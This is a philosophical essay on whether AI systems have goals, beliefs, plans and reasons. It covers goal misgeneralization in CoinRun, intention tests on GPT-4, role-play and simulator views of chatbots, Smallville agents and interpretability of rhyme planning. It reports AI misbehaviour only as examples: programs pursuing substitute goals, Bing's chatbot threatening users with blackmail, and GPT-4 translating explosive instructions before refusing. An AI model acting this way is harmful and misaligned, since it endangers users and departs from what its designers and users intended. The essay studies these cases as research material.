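Reinforcement learning does not require a program to want its reward, though people naturally describe it as if the program did. The reward is an input to the algorithm that adjusts the program during training. The CoinRun program saw only the screen, and after training the researchers can remove the reward and the algorithm without affecting how the program plays.

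A reward can therefore favour one policy over another only where the two earn different amounts. "Go right" and "go to the coin" produce the same moves whenever the coin is at the end, so each earns 10 points and the reward favours neither. Langosco and colleagues expect a program to learn a substitute goal instead of the intended one when the substitute is easier to learn, either because it depends on simpler features or because it brings success more often. Going right is the same in every level, whereas a program that goes for the coin has to recognise the coin.

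Shah and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary assistant that learns Alice's flight preferences from her past bookings. It scores each flight with a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it is at night. Alice once chose a non-stop night flight costing 7 over a night flight costing 4 with one stop and a daytime flight costing 8 with one stop. Her real weights are −1 for cost, −5 for a stop and −3 for night, so the three flights score −10, −12 and −13, and the one she chose comes first. The assistant happens to learn the weights 1, −5 and 2, which give scores of 9, 1 and 3 and also put her choice first. But these weights favour expensive night flights, and the next time there is a real choice, the assistant books the flight she would like least. Its explicit goal, given by the three weights, fits everything Alice has shown it but is not her goal.

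A program can fail to aim at the reward even when it can observe it. Shah and colleagues describe a program in a three-dimensional world that earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and penalties for visiting them in the wrong order. It could observe the rewards it had already received. During training, another character often showed it the correct order, and it learned to follow. The researchers then replaced this guide with one that took a wrong order. The program kept following despite repeated penalties, and did far worse than it would have by moving at random. Training a system on a reward therefore doesn't guarantee that it will aim at that reward, though some trained systems may.

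### Guaranteeing the outcome

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a way to find out what a system is after. An agent intends to cause an outcome by its action if, were some other action guaranteed to cause that outcome too, the other action would be just as good for the agent. Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends them to grow. The definition deliberately excludes side effects, even ones the agent foresees. Slightly simplified, the condition is:

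*E*<sub>π</sub>[*U*] ≤ *E*<sub>π′</sub>[*U* with *Y* fixed in *W*]

Here π is the agent's policy, π′ is some alternative, and *U* is utility, a measure of how good things are for the agent. *E* means the expected value, the average over what might happen. On the right-hand side, the agent follows π′, but in the circumstances *W* we set the outcomes *Y* to whatever they would have been under π. The agent intends these outcomes if the inequality holds but would stop holding if we left out any of the outcomes or circumstances. This last requirement excludes irrelevant outcomes, such as the newsletter Alice receives because she gave money to a charity.

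Suppose, for illustration, that a CoinRun character that runs right reaches the coin at the end in 90 per cent of levels and dies in the rest, and that the alternative is to stand still. Suppose also that the program's utility depends only on getting the coin, which is worth 10. Running has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and standing still has 0. Now suppose that somebody hands the character the coin, wherever it is, in the 90 per cent of levels where running would have got it. Standing still is then worth 9 too. The inequality holds, since 9 ≤ 9, so the program intends to get the coin. If somebody handed over the coin in only 80 per cent of levels, standing still would be worth 8 and the inequality would fail, so *W* must include the full 90 per cent.

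For a program that cares only about being at the right-hand end, again with a utility of 10, running is also worth 9. It does not intend to get the coin, because its utility would be 0 if somebody handed it the coin while it stood still. It does intend to reach the end, because standing still would be worth 9 if somebody carried it there in those same levels. The coin-loving program also intends to reach the end, as long as the coin is there, because being carried there would get it the coin, and Ward and colleagues count the means to an intended outcome as intended. In the training levels, therefore, only the test of handing each program the coin distinguishes the two.

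These calculations assume that we know the program's utilities, which we usually don't. Ward and colleagues therefore also give a behavioural version, in which an experimenter guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system's policy changes. They prove that the two versions agree if the system acts optimally under every change to its environment and keeps its original policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative.

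Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural version to CoinRun by considering what happens when the coin lies directly in front of the character. The program trained with the coin at the end still runs to the end, so it did not intend to get the coin. The program trained with varied coin positions goes for the coin and gives up travelling to the end, so it did intend to get it. But a coin within reach is not quite guaranteed, and the comparison most directly shows that the second program's route depends on where the coin is. A strict test would credit the program with the coin and let the level continue, which the ordinary game does not allow. The second program has never met such a level, so it isn't obvious what it would do, and it might simply keep running. Ward and colleagues acknowledge a different limit. They cannot check every combination of outcomes, so their result for the first program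 is only that getting the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for its policy.

### The ambulance, the banana and the translation

Guaranteeing an outcome is easier with a language model, because the experimenter can write in the prompt that it has happened. Ward and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. In one test, a user who feared they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call emergency services and not treat themselves. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended an aspirin, provided the user was not allergic. The researchers take this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help.

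In another test, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana" once. Asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, it agreed that this was a great choice and stopped hinting. If the user suggested an apple, it kept trying, so it intended the user to say "banana" and did not intend them to say "apple". When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 steered the user towards "monkey" and, after they said it, towards "banana".

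The translation case went less well. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text into English. The text gave instructions for making the explosive C-4, and GPT-4 translated it. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Because GPT-4's behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, Ward and colleagues say that a naive reading of the definition implies it intended the user to know how to make C-4. They offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised that the instructions were for C-4 until the user named it. In that case it resembles a man in a standard philosophical example, who sets out to kill his uncle and on the way accidentally runs over a pedestrian, not knowing that the pedestrian is his uncle. Or GPT-4 may have recognised the instructions all along, and the explicit mention of C-4 led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful.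 On the second explanation, the original translation may have been an intentional case of telling someone how to make an explosive.

The added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and put the word "C-4" into the prompt, so either could explain GPT-4's refusal. A prompt in which the user mentions C-4 but says they have no idea how to make it could separate the two. If GPT-4 still refused, the guarantee would not be needed to explain the refusal. The banana test is more convincing because it has this kind of control: the apple prompt names a fruit without achieving the goal. The ambulance test has no control, and a system that had only learned which advice goes with which situation would pass it. Block's machine would also pass if its programmers had written sensible replies to both messages.

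These demonstrations used a few prompts, and Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far language models meet the definition's assumptions. In a later paper on whether AI systems could be persons, Ward found the evidence about current systems, including their agency, "surprisingly inconclusive".

### What learning adds

We can also ask how a system came to do what it does. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske discussed the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends as the temperature changes and so operates a switch. An engineer connected the strip to the switch because its bending indicates the temperature, so the connection serves the engineer's purpose. When an animal learns, nobody makes the connection for it. Suppose a rat gets food if it presses a lever while a light is on. Gradually, the inner state that indicates the light starts to cause the pressing, and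 it does so *because* it indicates the light. Dretske thought the state thereby acquires the function of indicating the light, and that what it indicates can then help explain why the rat presses.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin applied this idea to machine learning in a 2022 paper. A program that learns to label photographs learns to respond selectively to its inputs, but it only learns to give a better answer to each photograph separately. A reinforcement learner learns from the consequences of its outputs, including how they change the situations it will face next. Butlin argued that this makes reinforcement learners agents with goals, unlike systems trained only on correct answers. The CoinRun program fits his description well. Jumping over a monster earns no reward, and training strengthened the jump only because a coin came later, so the jump has a purpose even though no programmer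 wrote a rule about jumping.

The program's history can give a different answer. On the classical account that Barandiaran and Rama describe in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, the function of a trait is the effect it had during natural selection. If we treat training as a kind of selection, the function of running right is to get the coin, because that is why training strengthened it. On this account, a program that runs past the coin is failing at its own goal, whereas Langosco and colleagues would say that it is pursuing a different one.

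With people, we can accept both descriptions because we can distinguish what a person wants from the functions of their tastes. A taste for sweet things may have the function of getting us energy, but someone who enjoys an artificially sweetened drink still gets what they wanted. It is unclear what in the CoinRun program would correspond to a want, and so unclear what would make one account of its goal better than the other.

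### Goals that somebody else set

In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, Shea (2026) argues that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, do have purposes, but that people impose them from outside, while living things have purposes of their own. He says that this holds even when an AI system pursues a goal that conflicts with what people want. CoinRun shows why he needs to add this. Nobody wanted a program that ran to the end of the level, and no reward favoured it over one that went for the coin, so people did not literally give it that goal. But it doesn't follow that the goal was the program's own, just as we don't conclude that a clock has purposes of its own when it runs fast and shows a time its maker did not intend.

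The usual reply, which Sebo made at the Montreal symposium that Facal summarises, is that biology and upbringing set human goals too. Langosco and colleagues draw a similar parallel with evolution. Evolution selects for having descendants, yet people tend to care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have, much as training selected for getting the coin and produced a program that ran to the right. Unlike evolution, a designer is a person with plans, but so are parents, and a woman whose parents raised her to take over the family farm may want to run it as much as anyone wants anything. If we found out that somebody had designed the first human beings, our hunger would still be ours. So the reply seems to succeed against any version of the objection that depends only on who put the goal there.

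Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* defines agency more strictly, as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and suggests testing whether a system can refuse a task on the basis of its own values or interests. Refusing is not enough, since GPT-4 refused to translate the instructions once the user named the explosive. The refusal has to come from the system's own values, but the test was meant to establish whether a trained system has any. If the definition means that goals must have no outside source, it is also too demanding, because no human goal would qualify. If it means only that an agent can examine its goals and reject some of them, it describes full-blown agency, and a cat stalking a bird would not count as an agent.

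Shea's own version does not depend on who chose the goal. He says that in the natural world purposes arise "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour", in a way that is absent from current AI systems. This can be illustrated by a dog that learns to sit for a biscuit. The trainer chose the task, but the biscuit works as a reward because the dog gets hungry and eating keeps it alive. The CoinRun program's 10 points met no need that it already had, and the program was no better or worse off for getting them. This comes close to the normativity condition of Barandiaran and colleagues, although Shea denies that the difference depends on biology as such. Butlin could point out that the program's success did affect it during training, by strengthening the dispositions that had produced that success. This is a kind of loop, but the designers could have rewarded the opposite behaviour just as easily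 and nothing in the program would have prevented this, whereas a trainer would have little success rewarding a dog with something that made it ill.

Shea thinks AI systems could come to have purposes of their own and sees "tiny hints" of this already. He regards this as one of several possible paths, and argues that if we recognise that, we can choose to make AI systems more powerful as tools without giving them purposes of their own.

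## Is a chatbot an agent, a tool or a simulator?

It is harder to say whether a chatbot has purposes than whether the CoinRun program does, because a chatbot produces sentences that would express beliefs and wishes if a person said them. In *What are large language models doing?* (2024), the philosopher Keith Frankish reports asking ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of OpenAI's chatbot, about the novelist Honoré de Balzac. It replied that Balzac had married Ewelina Hańska in Berdychiv, Ukraine. When Frankish asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, it said no, and it said that the bride was in Berdychiv too. He then asked it to suppose that Balzac was the favourite author of someone called Sally, who wanted to visit the town where her favourite author got married. ChatGPT replied that she should go to Berdychiv.

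A database could not have answered all these questions by repeating a stored entry for the wedding's location. Answering them required inferring that a bride attends her own wedding and that a person in Berdychiv is not in Rome. Philosophers disagree about whether ChatGPT did this as an agent with beliefs and desires, as a tool that processes text, or as a simulator that produces the lines of a well-informed character.

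### The chat game

Frankish tries to be as generous to language models as he can. He distinguishes deep theories of belief, which require internal states that represent the world and that the system can use in reasoning, from shallow theories, which require only a disposition to respond in suitable ways across many situations. He adopts Dennett's shallow theory because it is more likely to credit a language model with beliefs.

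Nobody could predict ChatGPT's answers by tracing electrical impulses through a network with billions of parameters. Knowing what its designers built it to do helps a little more, since we can at least expect a suitable reply. But Frankish points out that we could expect the same of a chatbot in a language we can't read, without knowing what it would say. To predict that ChatGPT will send Sally to Berdychiv, we have to credit it with believing that Balzac got married there. On Dennett's view, a system that we can reliably predict in this way really has the beliefs we credit it with, so ChatGPT would have millions of them.

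Beliefs alone don't move anyone to speak. J. L. Austin distinguished saying something ("you should go") from what the speaker does in saying it (advising someone) and what the speaker brings about by saying it (convincing them). People usually speak because they want to do one of the last two. Under the intentional stance, we ascribe to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs, and Frankish finds no need that a language model would meet by informing or advising anybody. It doesn't have to keep itself alive or reproduce, and it doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation. He concludes that it has no desire to communicate, so it is puzzling that it says anything.

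Frankish models his solution on chess programs. The simplest desire that makes sense of a chess program's moves is a desire to play chess, since the program doesn't play for enjoyment or to pass the time. Frankish thinks a language model similarly wants to play "the chat game", in which a single player receives text from an unknown source and has to reply in a way that would be cooperative in a human conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice took this to mean being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Users can change the rules for one session, for instance by asking for fiction or verse. On Frankish's view, ChatGPT said that Balzac married in Berdychiv because it wanted to play and believed that this was a good move. It wasn't informing him of anything, and language models never assert, advise or warn. He calls them "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", where "conative" means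 having to do with wanting.

Frankish accepts that we might predict what people say quite well by supposing that they are playing the chat game too, but their words are connected with everything else they do, and we need to ascribe many more desires to make sense of all of it. He also considers whether a language model might want only to predict the next word. To predict the Balzac answers that way, we would have to ascribe very detailed beliefs about sequences of words, and we would do no better than someone who knew how the system was designed.

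The weakest step in Frankish's argument seems to be the claim that a language model has no communicative desires because it has no needs. He lets successful prediction decide which beliefs a system has, but not which desires. In the banana test by Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 kept hinting to a user who had said "apple" and stopped hinting when the user had said "banana". An observer who thinks GPT-4 wants the user to say "banana" would predict both, and this is a desire to affect the hearer, which Frankish says no language model has. He could reply that the instruction changed the rules of the game for that session, so each hint was just a good move. But to work out which moves are good, the observer has to ask what would get the user to say "banana", so the aim of affecting the hearer is part of the game.

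### An object that nobody chose

Frankish assumes there is one player with one set of beliefs. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) reject this assumption in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. To make a chatbot, developers put a hidden passage before the conversation that describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The language model then continues the text as someone fitting that description would. Shanahan and his colleagues call this role play.

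Role play can explain some strange behaviour by chatbots. In February 2023, after Microsoft built a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine, users reported that the chatbot had threatened them with blackmail or declared its love. Rejected lovers and computers that turn on their makers are stock characters in fiction. When a conversation starts to resemble one of these stories, the model becomes likely to continue it with the character's lines.

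A chatbot is more like an improviser, whose part takes shape during the performance, than an actor who has studied one part in advance. For this reason Shanahan and colleagues also use a second picture, which they credit to Janus (2022). In this picture, the language model and the software that samples from it form a simulator, and the characters it produces are simulacra. Many characters are consistent with the first few lines of a conversation. The system keeps a probability distribution over all of them rather than selecting one, and the distribution narrows as the conversation goes on.

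"Role Play with Large Language Models" compares a chatbot with a person in the game of twenty questions, where one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. A person picks an object at the start and keeps to it. A chatbot in this role produces each answer to fit the answers before it, without having picked anything. We can check this if the chatbot has a button for regenerating its last reply. The guesser gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the answer. Sometimes the chatbot will name a different object that also fits everything it said earlier.

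The test works because the model computes its probabilities from the preceding text, which regenerating leaves unchanged, so only the random selection of tokens differs. Suppose four objects still fit the answers and are equally likely. A player who had chosen one would name it every time, whereas a system that hadn't chosen would name the same object in all five replies with probability (1/4)<sup>4</sup>, or 1/256. Five identical replies would still not prove that the system had chosen, because perhaps only one object fitted the answers or the model strongly favoured one. Shanahan and colleagues give no figures for how often the object changes, but even one change is hard to explain if the chatbot had settled on an object.

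Something similar may have happened with Balzac. Frankish mentions that in another of his trials, ChatGPT said the wedding was in Paris. Once the model's first answer in a conversation is "Berdychiv", that word is part of the text from which it produces its later answers. Those answers show that the model can work out what follows from a claim, but they are much weaker evidence that it would make the same claim in a new conversation, as we would expect of someone who believed it. On the simulator view, we can say that one character believed Balzac married in Berdychiv, another believed he married in Paris, and the system producing them believed neither.

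Shanahan and colleagues hold that a chatbot acts, but not *for itself*, and that the underlying simulator has no agency, beliefs or goals. They think users who trick a chatbot into abusive language have not uncovered its real character, because it has none. In one of their examples, a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup says that France are the champions. They describe it as playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018. But someone who sincerely held an out-of-date belief would say the same thing, so the example is as easy to explain on Frankish's view as on theirs.

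Shanahan and colleagues' argument is mainly about base models, which are language models before developers train them further to be helpful. Later training pushes a commercial chatbot towards one persona. If it plays the same character with nearly everyone, it becomes harder to say how this differs from having a character of its own. Shanahan and colleagues concede that when a chatbot can send emails, the distinction between acting for itself and playing a character that does so "starts to look a little moot".

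### Sentences without a speaker

At the Montreal symposium, Hattiangadi argued that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and so are not agents. If she is right, a chatbot is a tool. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), she and Anders Schoubye defend a narrower claim, that the models lack the particular intentions and beliefs that give words their meanings. They imagine that Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone who hears her assumes that she means the equipment, but most people would still say that her statement was false. So what she said depends on what she intended, even when her listeners can't tell. If a language model produces the same sentence without any such intention, nothing makes it a sentence about one kind of bat rather than the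 other. They argue that the same holds for every word, because marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves.

On one account, speakers don't have to think about meanings while speaking, since that requirement would rule out young children. They need only an implicit intention, meaning a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. The same account holds that a language model lacks even this. Software first divides the text into tokens according to how often strings of letters occur, without regard to meaning, and gives each token a number. The model handles only these numbers, which could just as well stand for protein sequences or the brain activity of a fish. Training then rewards predicting tokens, so if the model has any implicit intention, it is to predict the missing token. A person asked the way from Jackson Heights to New York University remembers things about trains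 and stations, while the model has stored only which tokens tend to follow which.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the model encodes "bat" in the same way whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment. This seems too simple. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain that the model only starts with the same encoding. Each layer then updates a word's representation using the words before it, so "bat" ends up with a different representation in a text about caves than in one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that any set of numbers has many possible interpretations, but the same seems true of patterns of activity in Sita's brain. They say that Sita has concepts, which do refer to bats, so the question is whether anything inside a model works as a concept does.

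People can learn a lot from a chatbot's outputs even if the outputs mean nothing, just as they learn the temperature from a thermometer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain knowledge from a chatbot. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, compares a model to an encyclopedia. Someone might remark that Wikipedia "knew" which country lies south of Rwanda, but this is a figure of speech. Even if the model knows which words are likely to follow which, Shanahan argues, knowing that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" is quite different from knowing that twinkle twinkle little, which doesn't even make sense.

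Shanahan makes this argument about the bare model. He thinks it does make sense to ask whether the whole system built around a model has beliefs. In his view, a simple question-answering system has none because it can't check what it says against the world, but his argument leaves open whether systems that look things up or run tests could have them.

The word "tool" can also mislead, because it describes what people use a thing for, and people can use agents too. A shepherd uses a sheepdog, for example. Frankish calls language models potentially very useful tools but also credits them with beliefs and one desire. Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are agents, but they also think "statistical device" is an inadequate description. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", an automaton that can carry out tasks structured by purposes without having any purpose of its own. They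 worry that people who dismiss it as a simple statistical processor will overlook how much it changes what its users do.

### The case for a mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the strongest view on the other side. Their Whole Hog Thesis is that language models like ChatGPT are full-blown linguistic and cognitive agents, with understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. (Bratman uses "full-blown" differently, for agents that govern their own motives.) They refuse to begin from the details of the computation, and regard remarks like "it is just predicting tokens" as a fallacy.

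Goldstein and Levinstein argue that since ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, it has beliefs and desires. Frankish would reject the premise, since he thinks ChatGPT only makes game moves that look like answers. Block's machine is also a problem for the argument, because it seems to answer questions but only looks up stored lines. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) raises a different objection, that Cappelen and Dever don't explore what a chatbot's communicative intentions could be.

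*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) also defends the agent view, arguing from definitions of belief and desire that we have good reason to regard many AI systems as agents. It counts an internal state as a belief if the state represents how the world is, and as a desire if the state represents a result to be achieved or ranks several possible results. Beliefs about the world might well help a system predict text, so the paper considers it "largely an empirical matter" whether language models have them.

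Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question in two, and first ask whether language models have internal states that represent the world. Philosophers have proposed conditions for this, including that the states carry information about the world, that they affect what the system does, and that a process of selection produced them. The two argue that language models meet all the main conditions. Their chief example is a model that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without any description of the board or the rules. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. The probe was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time.

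A probe can find information that a model never uses, so this result alone would not show that the model represents the board. But Goldstein and Levinstein also cite studies in which models' outputs depend on their internal states. The Othello researchers also excluded one of the four possible opening moves from the training games, and the model played equally well in games that began with it. This counts against the view that a model can have beliefs only about which tokens go together, at least for a world as small as an Othello board.

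Their second question is whether language models are disposed to act in the stable ways that beliefs and desires would lead us to expect, and they reach no verdict. They don't think it matters that a chatbot can only produce text, since a person who did everything by text could still have beliefs and desires. They mention experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. After playing the responder, ChatGPT-3 tended to make higher offers as the proposer, although ChatGPT-4 did not. The higher offers look like learning from experience, but a model trained on many descriptions of people playing such games might show the same pattern.

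They think the most serious problem is instability. A small change in the wording of a question can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the behaviour as directed at one goal. One response is that each conversation creates a new agent, so the agent playing chess on Tuesday has no interest in the poem that another agent wrote on Monday. This deals with the Balzac case, because one agent could believe the answer is Paris and another that it is Berdychiv. It doesn't deal with twenty questions, where the object can change within a single conversation. Another response is that the model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and may sometimes say things it doesn't believe. But almost any reply could be an attempt to please somebody, so it is hard to see what would count against this proposal.

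### Smallville

Shanahan and colleagues point out that the problem with twenty questions is easy to fix. The chatbot could write its chosen object in a hidden note at the start of the game. The note would then be part of the text from which it produces every answer, so regenerating the last reply would give the same object. Software that adds memory and plans to a language model works in much the same way.

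A widely discussed example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, describe how its inhabitants work. Each begins with a written backstory that gives its occupation, relationships and goals. It then goes through a loop:

1. **Observe.** The program records what happens around the agent as sentences in a file called the memory stream. The stream soon becomes very long, so the language model, a version of GPT-3.5, scores memories for importance and picks out those relevant to the situation.
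2. **Reflect.** The program asks the model for generalisations from these memories, for example about the agent's values and relationships.
3. **Plan.** Each day the model writes a detailed plan from the agent's memories and goals. The program adds the plan to the memory stream, where it guides what the agent does, and the agent can revise it if something unexpected happens.

One agent's backstory gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what they would like to do at the party, and worked their suggestions into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that little besides the party would explain these conversations. They think the best candidates for an agent's beliefs are the sentences in its memory stream, and that language agents of this sort are "full-fledged planning agents".

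A sentence in a file isn't usually a belief. A diary may contain many things that nobody believes any more. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that the sentences in the memory stream play the right role for beliefs, because the program passes them to the model when the agent is deciding what to do. Frankish describes something similar in people. He thinks that people have ordinary beliefs but also commit themselves to using certain sentences as premises. For example, someone who accepts that they should avoid monosodium glutamate, and that a certain brand of crackers contains it, will leave the crackers alone. He thinks a language model has the sentences but lacks the more basic abilities people rely on to use them. In Smallville, the surrounding program puts the sentences to use, at least in part.

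The party also weakens Frankish's case for crediting a language model with only one desire. He ascribes more desires to people because their words are connected with the rest of their behaviour, but what the Smallville agent wrote about the party was also connected with where it went and whom it met. He could still reply that the agent had no more needs than a chatbot, and that even its walks around town were descriptions in words, so it was only playing a longer chat game. This reply is less convincing for a coding agent, which changes files that other people use.

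### Does it stick to the plan?

To decide whether these are planning agents in Bratman's sense, we need to know what he means by a plan. Plans are partial, settling some things and leaving others for later. They are hierarchical, with plans about means inside plans about ends. They also resist reconsideration. Someone who decides on Monday to visit her sister on Saturday has settled where she will be without choosing a train. When she does choose one, she chooses it as a means to the visit, and she doesn't rethink the trip every time a friend suggests something else to do.

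The table applies these three marks to the Smallville agent, and also to coding agents as Goldstein and Levinstein describe them.

| Mark of a plan | Smallville agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Partial | Partly: it left the party's activities open until residents had made suggestions, but its daily plans were detailed | Yes: a list of steps leaves the code still to write |
| Hierarchical | Yes: the invitations served the party | Yes: it divides the user's objective into smaller goals |
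| Resistant to reconsideration | Unclear: its plan stays in memory, but it can revise the plan during the day | Unclear: it often follows its list, but tries something else when a plan fails |

The question is therefore mostly about the last row. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) say that coding agents often write an explicit list of steps and then follow it, and that they can work towards a goal through many rounds of writing and testing code. They call this striking new evidence, but give no figures for how often agents keep to their lists. A system that never comes across an alternative will also follow its plan without having to resist anything, so following a plan doesn't show that a system resists reconsideration.

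Suppose a coding agent has two about equally good ways of fixing a bug and has begun on one of them. A test result then slightly favours the other. Bratman's kind of planner would usually carry on, because starting again takes time and wastes the work already done, but it would switch if the result showed that the first method couldn't succeed. A system that compared all its options afresh at every step would switch in both cases, even if it kept a written plan, while one that just worked through its list would switch in neither. An experimenter could use pairs of cases like this to find out which of the three an agent resembles.

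There is some reason to expect agents to do badly on such tests. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a 2025 paper in which Raphaël Millière argues that current methods of training models to behave well give them shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt, rather than an ability to deliberate about norms. Early training, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's request all influence an agent's behaviour, with no clear order of priority. If so, a stray sentence in a file might divert an agent from its plan without giving it a reason to change course. That would be evidence against its having a plan in Bratman's sense, whereas changing course because a test failed would not. But Millière was writing about conflicts between norms, so his argument is only indirect evidence about how well agents keep to plans.

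Goldstein and Levinstein also doubt that agents have lasting beliefs, since each session starts with no memory of earlier ones. This matters less for a plan to fix a bug in the next hour than for what Bratman calls a policy, such as exercising once a week, which would need a memory that outlasts the session. The Smallville agents had a memory that lasted from day to day.

An experimenter could also test whether a written plan affects what an agent does by editing the plan between two steps and seeing whether the agent follows the new version. If the agent ignores the change, the plan was only a piece of text it produced. If it follows the edited plan, the plan guides its behaviour, but the plan then seems to belong to the whole system rather than to the language model. Developers could replace the model halfway through a task and keep the notes, and the new model would probably carry on with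 the same plan. People write their plans down too, but someone who loses her diary will usually remember that she was going to visit her sister. If the software removed the plan and the conversation from a language model's text, the model would have no record of having planned anything.

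## Do models act for reasons? A planned rhyme and an unmentioned hint

A language model can also plan without writing anything down. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, writes a rhyming couplet, researchers can sometimes find the last word of the second line represented inside the model before it writes any of that line. If they swap in a different word, the model often writes a different line that leads up to the new word. This looks like doing one thing for the sake of another, but a thing can have inner causes without having reasons. A crack in a plate may cause it to break without being the plate's reason for breaking.

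Whether the planned rhyme is more like a reason or more like a crack depends on what makes something the reason for which an agent acted. Davidson argued that such a reason must both make sense of the action and cause it.

### Having a reason and acting on it

When Davidson published his 1963 paper, many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they would have denied that "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" names a cause of the kneeling. In the paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001), he defends the older view that such explanations do name causes. He calls the pair of attitudes behind an action its primary reason. The pair consists of a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind and the belief that this action is of that kind. A pro attitude may be a desire, a passing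 urge, a moral view or a sense of duty. People seldom mention both attitudes. A man who says he is pulling up weeds because he wants a beautiful lawn needn't add that he thinks weeding will help.

Larry liked Gus's cream soda but went to him for a haircut, so he had a reason for going that he didn't act on. Davidson raised the same problem with a man who exercises and wants to lose weight, asking what makes it true that he exercises because he wants to lose weight. Davidson again answered that the man's desire, together with his belief that exercise would help, caused him to exercise.

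A. I. Melden, one of the philosophers Davidson was answering, thought we explain an action by putting it in its context. For example, we explain why a driver raises his arm by saying that he is coming up to a turn, knows he ought to signal, and knows that drivers signal by raising an arm. Davidson replied that this shows only that the driver had a reason to raise his arm, since he might have raised it to wave to someone. The argument is more a challenge than a proof, as Davidson admitted when he said that the causal account was the best one "failing a satisfactory alternative". Löhrer and Sehon think they have an alternative, based on what the agent would have done if the facts had been different.

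Another objection was that causes require laws, and no strict law connects wanting to lose weight with exercising. Davidson agreed that there was no such law but denied that this mattered. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody expects a law connecting page 5 events with page 13 events, but some law covers the two events under other descriptions, probably ones that don't mention hurricanes either. Similarly, the laws that connect reasons with actions might be neurological or physical. If Davidson is right, the fact that a language model's workings are all arithmetic doesn't show that it has no reasons. We would also have to show that no part of the arithmetic counts as a desire or a belief under another description.

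The contents of a primary reason fit a pattern that goes back to Aristotle, the practical syllogism. Its major premise gives the agent's goal and its minor premise gives the agent's view of how to reach it. Davidson's example is someone who adds sage to a stew to improve the taste:

1. It is desirable to improve the taste of the stew.
2. Adding sage will improve its taste.
3. So adding sage is, in that respect, desirable.

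Davidson required only that the cook have attitudes from which she could have reasoned this way, if she had been aware of them and had the time. She doesn't have to actually go through the steps.

The words "in that respect" matter because reasons can conflict. If one of the guests can't stand sage, the cook can construct an equally good syllogism against adding it, and she can't accept both conclusions as verdicts on what to do. Davidson at first thought that an action's desirability followed deductively from the agent's reasons, but he gave this up because it left no room for such conflicts, or for people who act against their own better judgement. A person can also hold both premises, never put them together, and so not act on them. The syllogism therefore specifies what the agent's attitudes have to be about, but not whether they led to the action. Someone who wants to show that a model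 acted for a reason has to establish both that it had attitudes with the right content and that those attitudes led to the action.

### The word at the end of the line

The rhyme experiment comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic. A model's internal activity is hard to interpret directly because a single artificial neuron usually has several unrelated functions. The researchers therefore built a substitute that approximates the model using 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as a particular word or a kind of sentiment. For a given prompt, they traced which features activated which others. They used this to form a hypothesis about how the model had produced its output, then tested it by turning features up or down in the original model.

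The researchers asked for a couplet and supplied a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found much of the relevant activity at the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two rhyming words, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, combining sound and meaning only at the last word.

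When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead, and the words in the middle of the line changed too. The word "like" had depended partly on "rabbit", since a comparison is a natural way to get from a hungry man to a rabbit. Injecting a feature for "green", taken from another poem, also changed the last word. This intervention had an effect only at the line break. The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70 per cent of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, the model wrote about "the path of a lone white rabbit".

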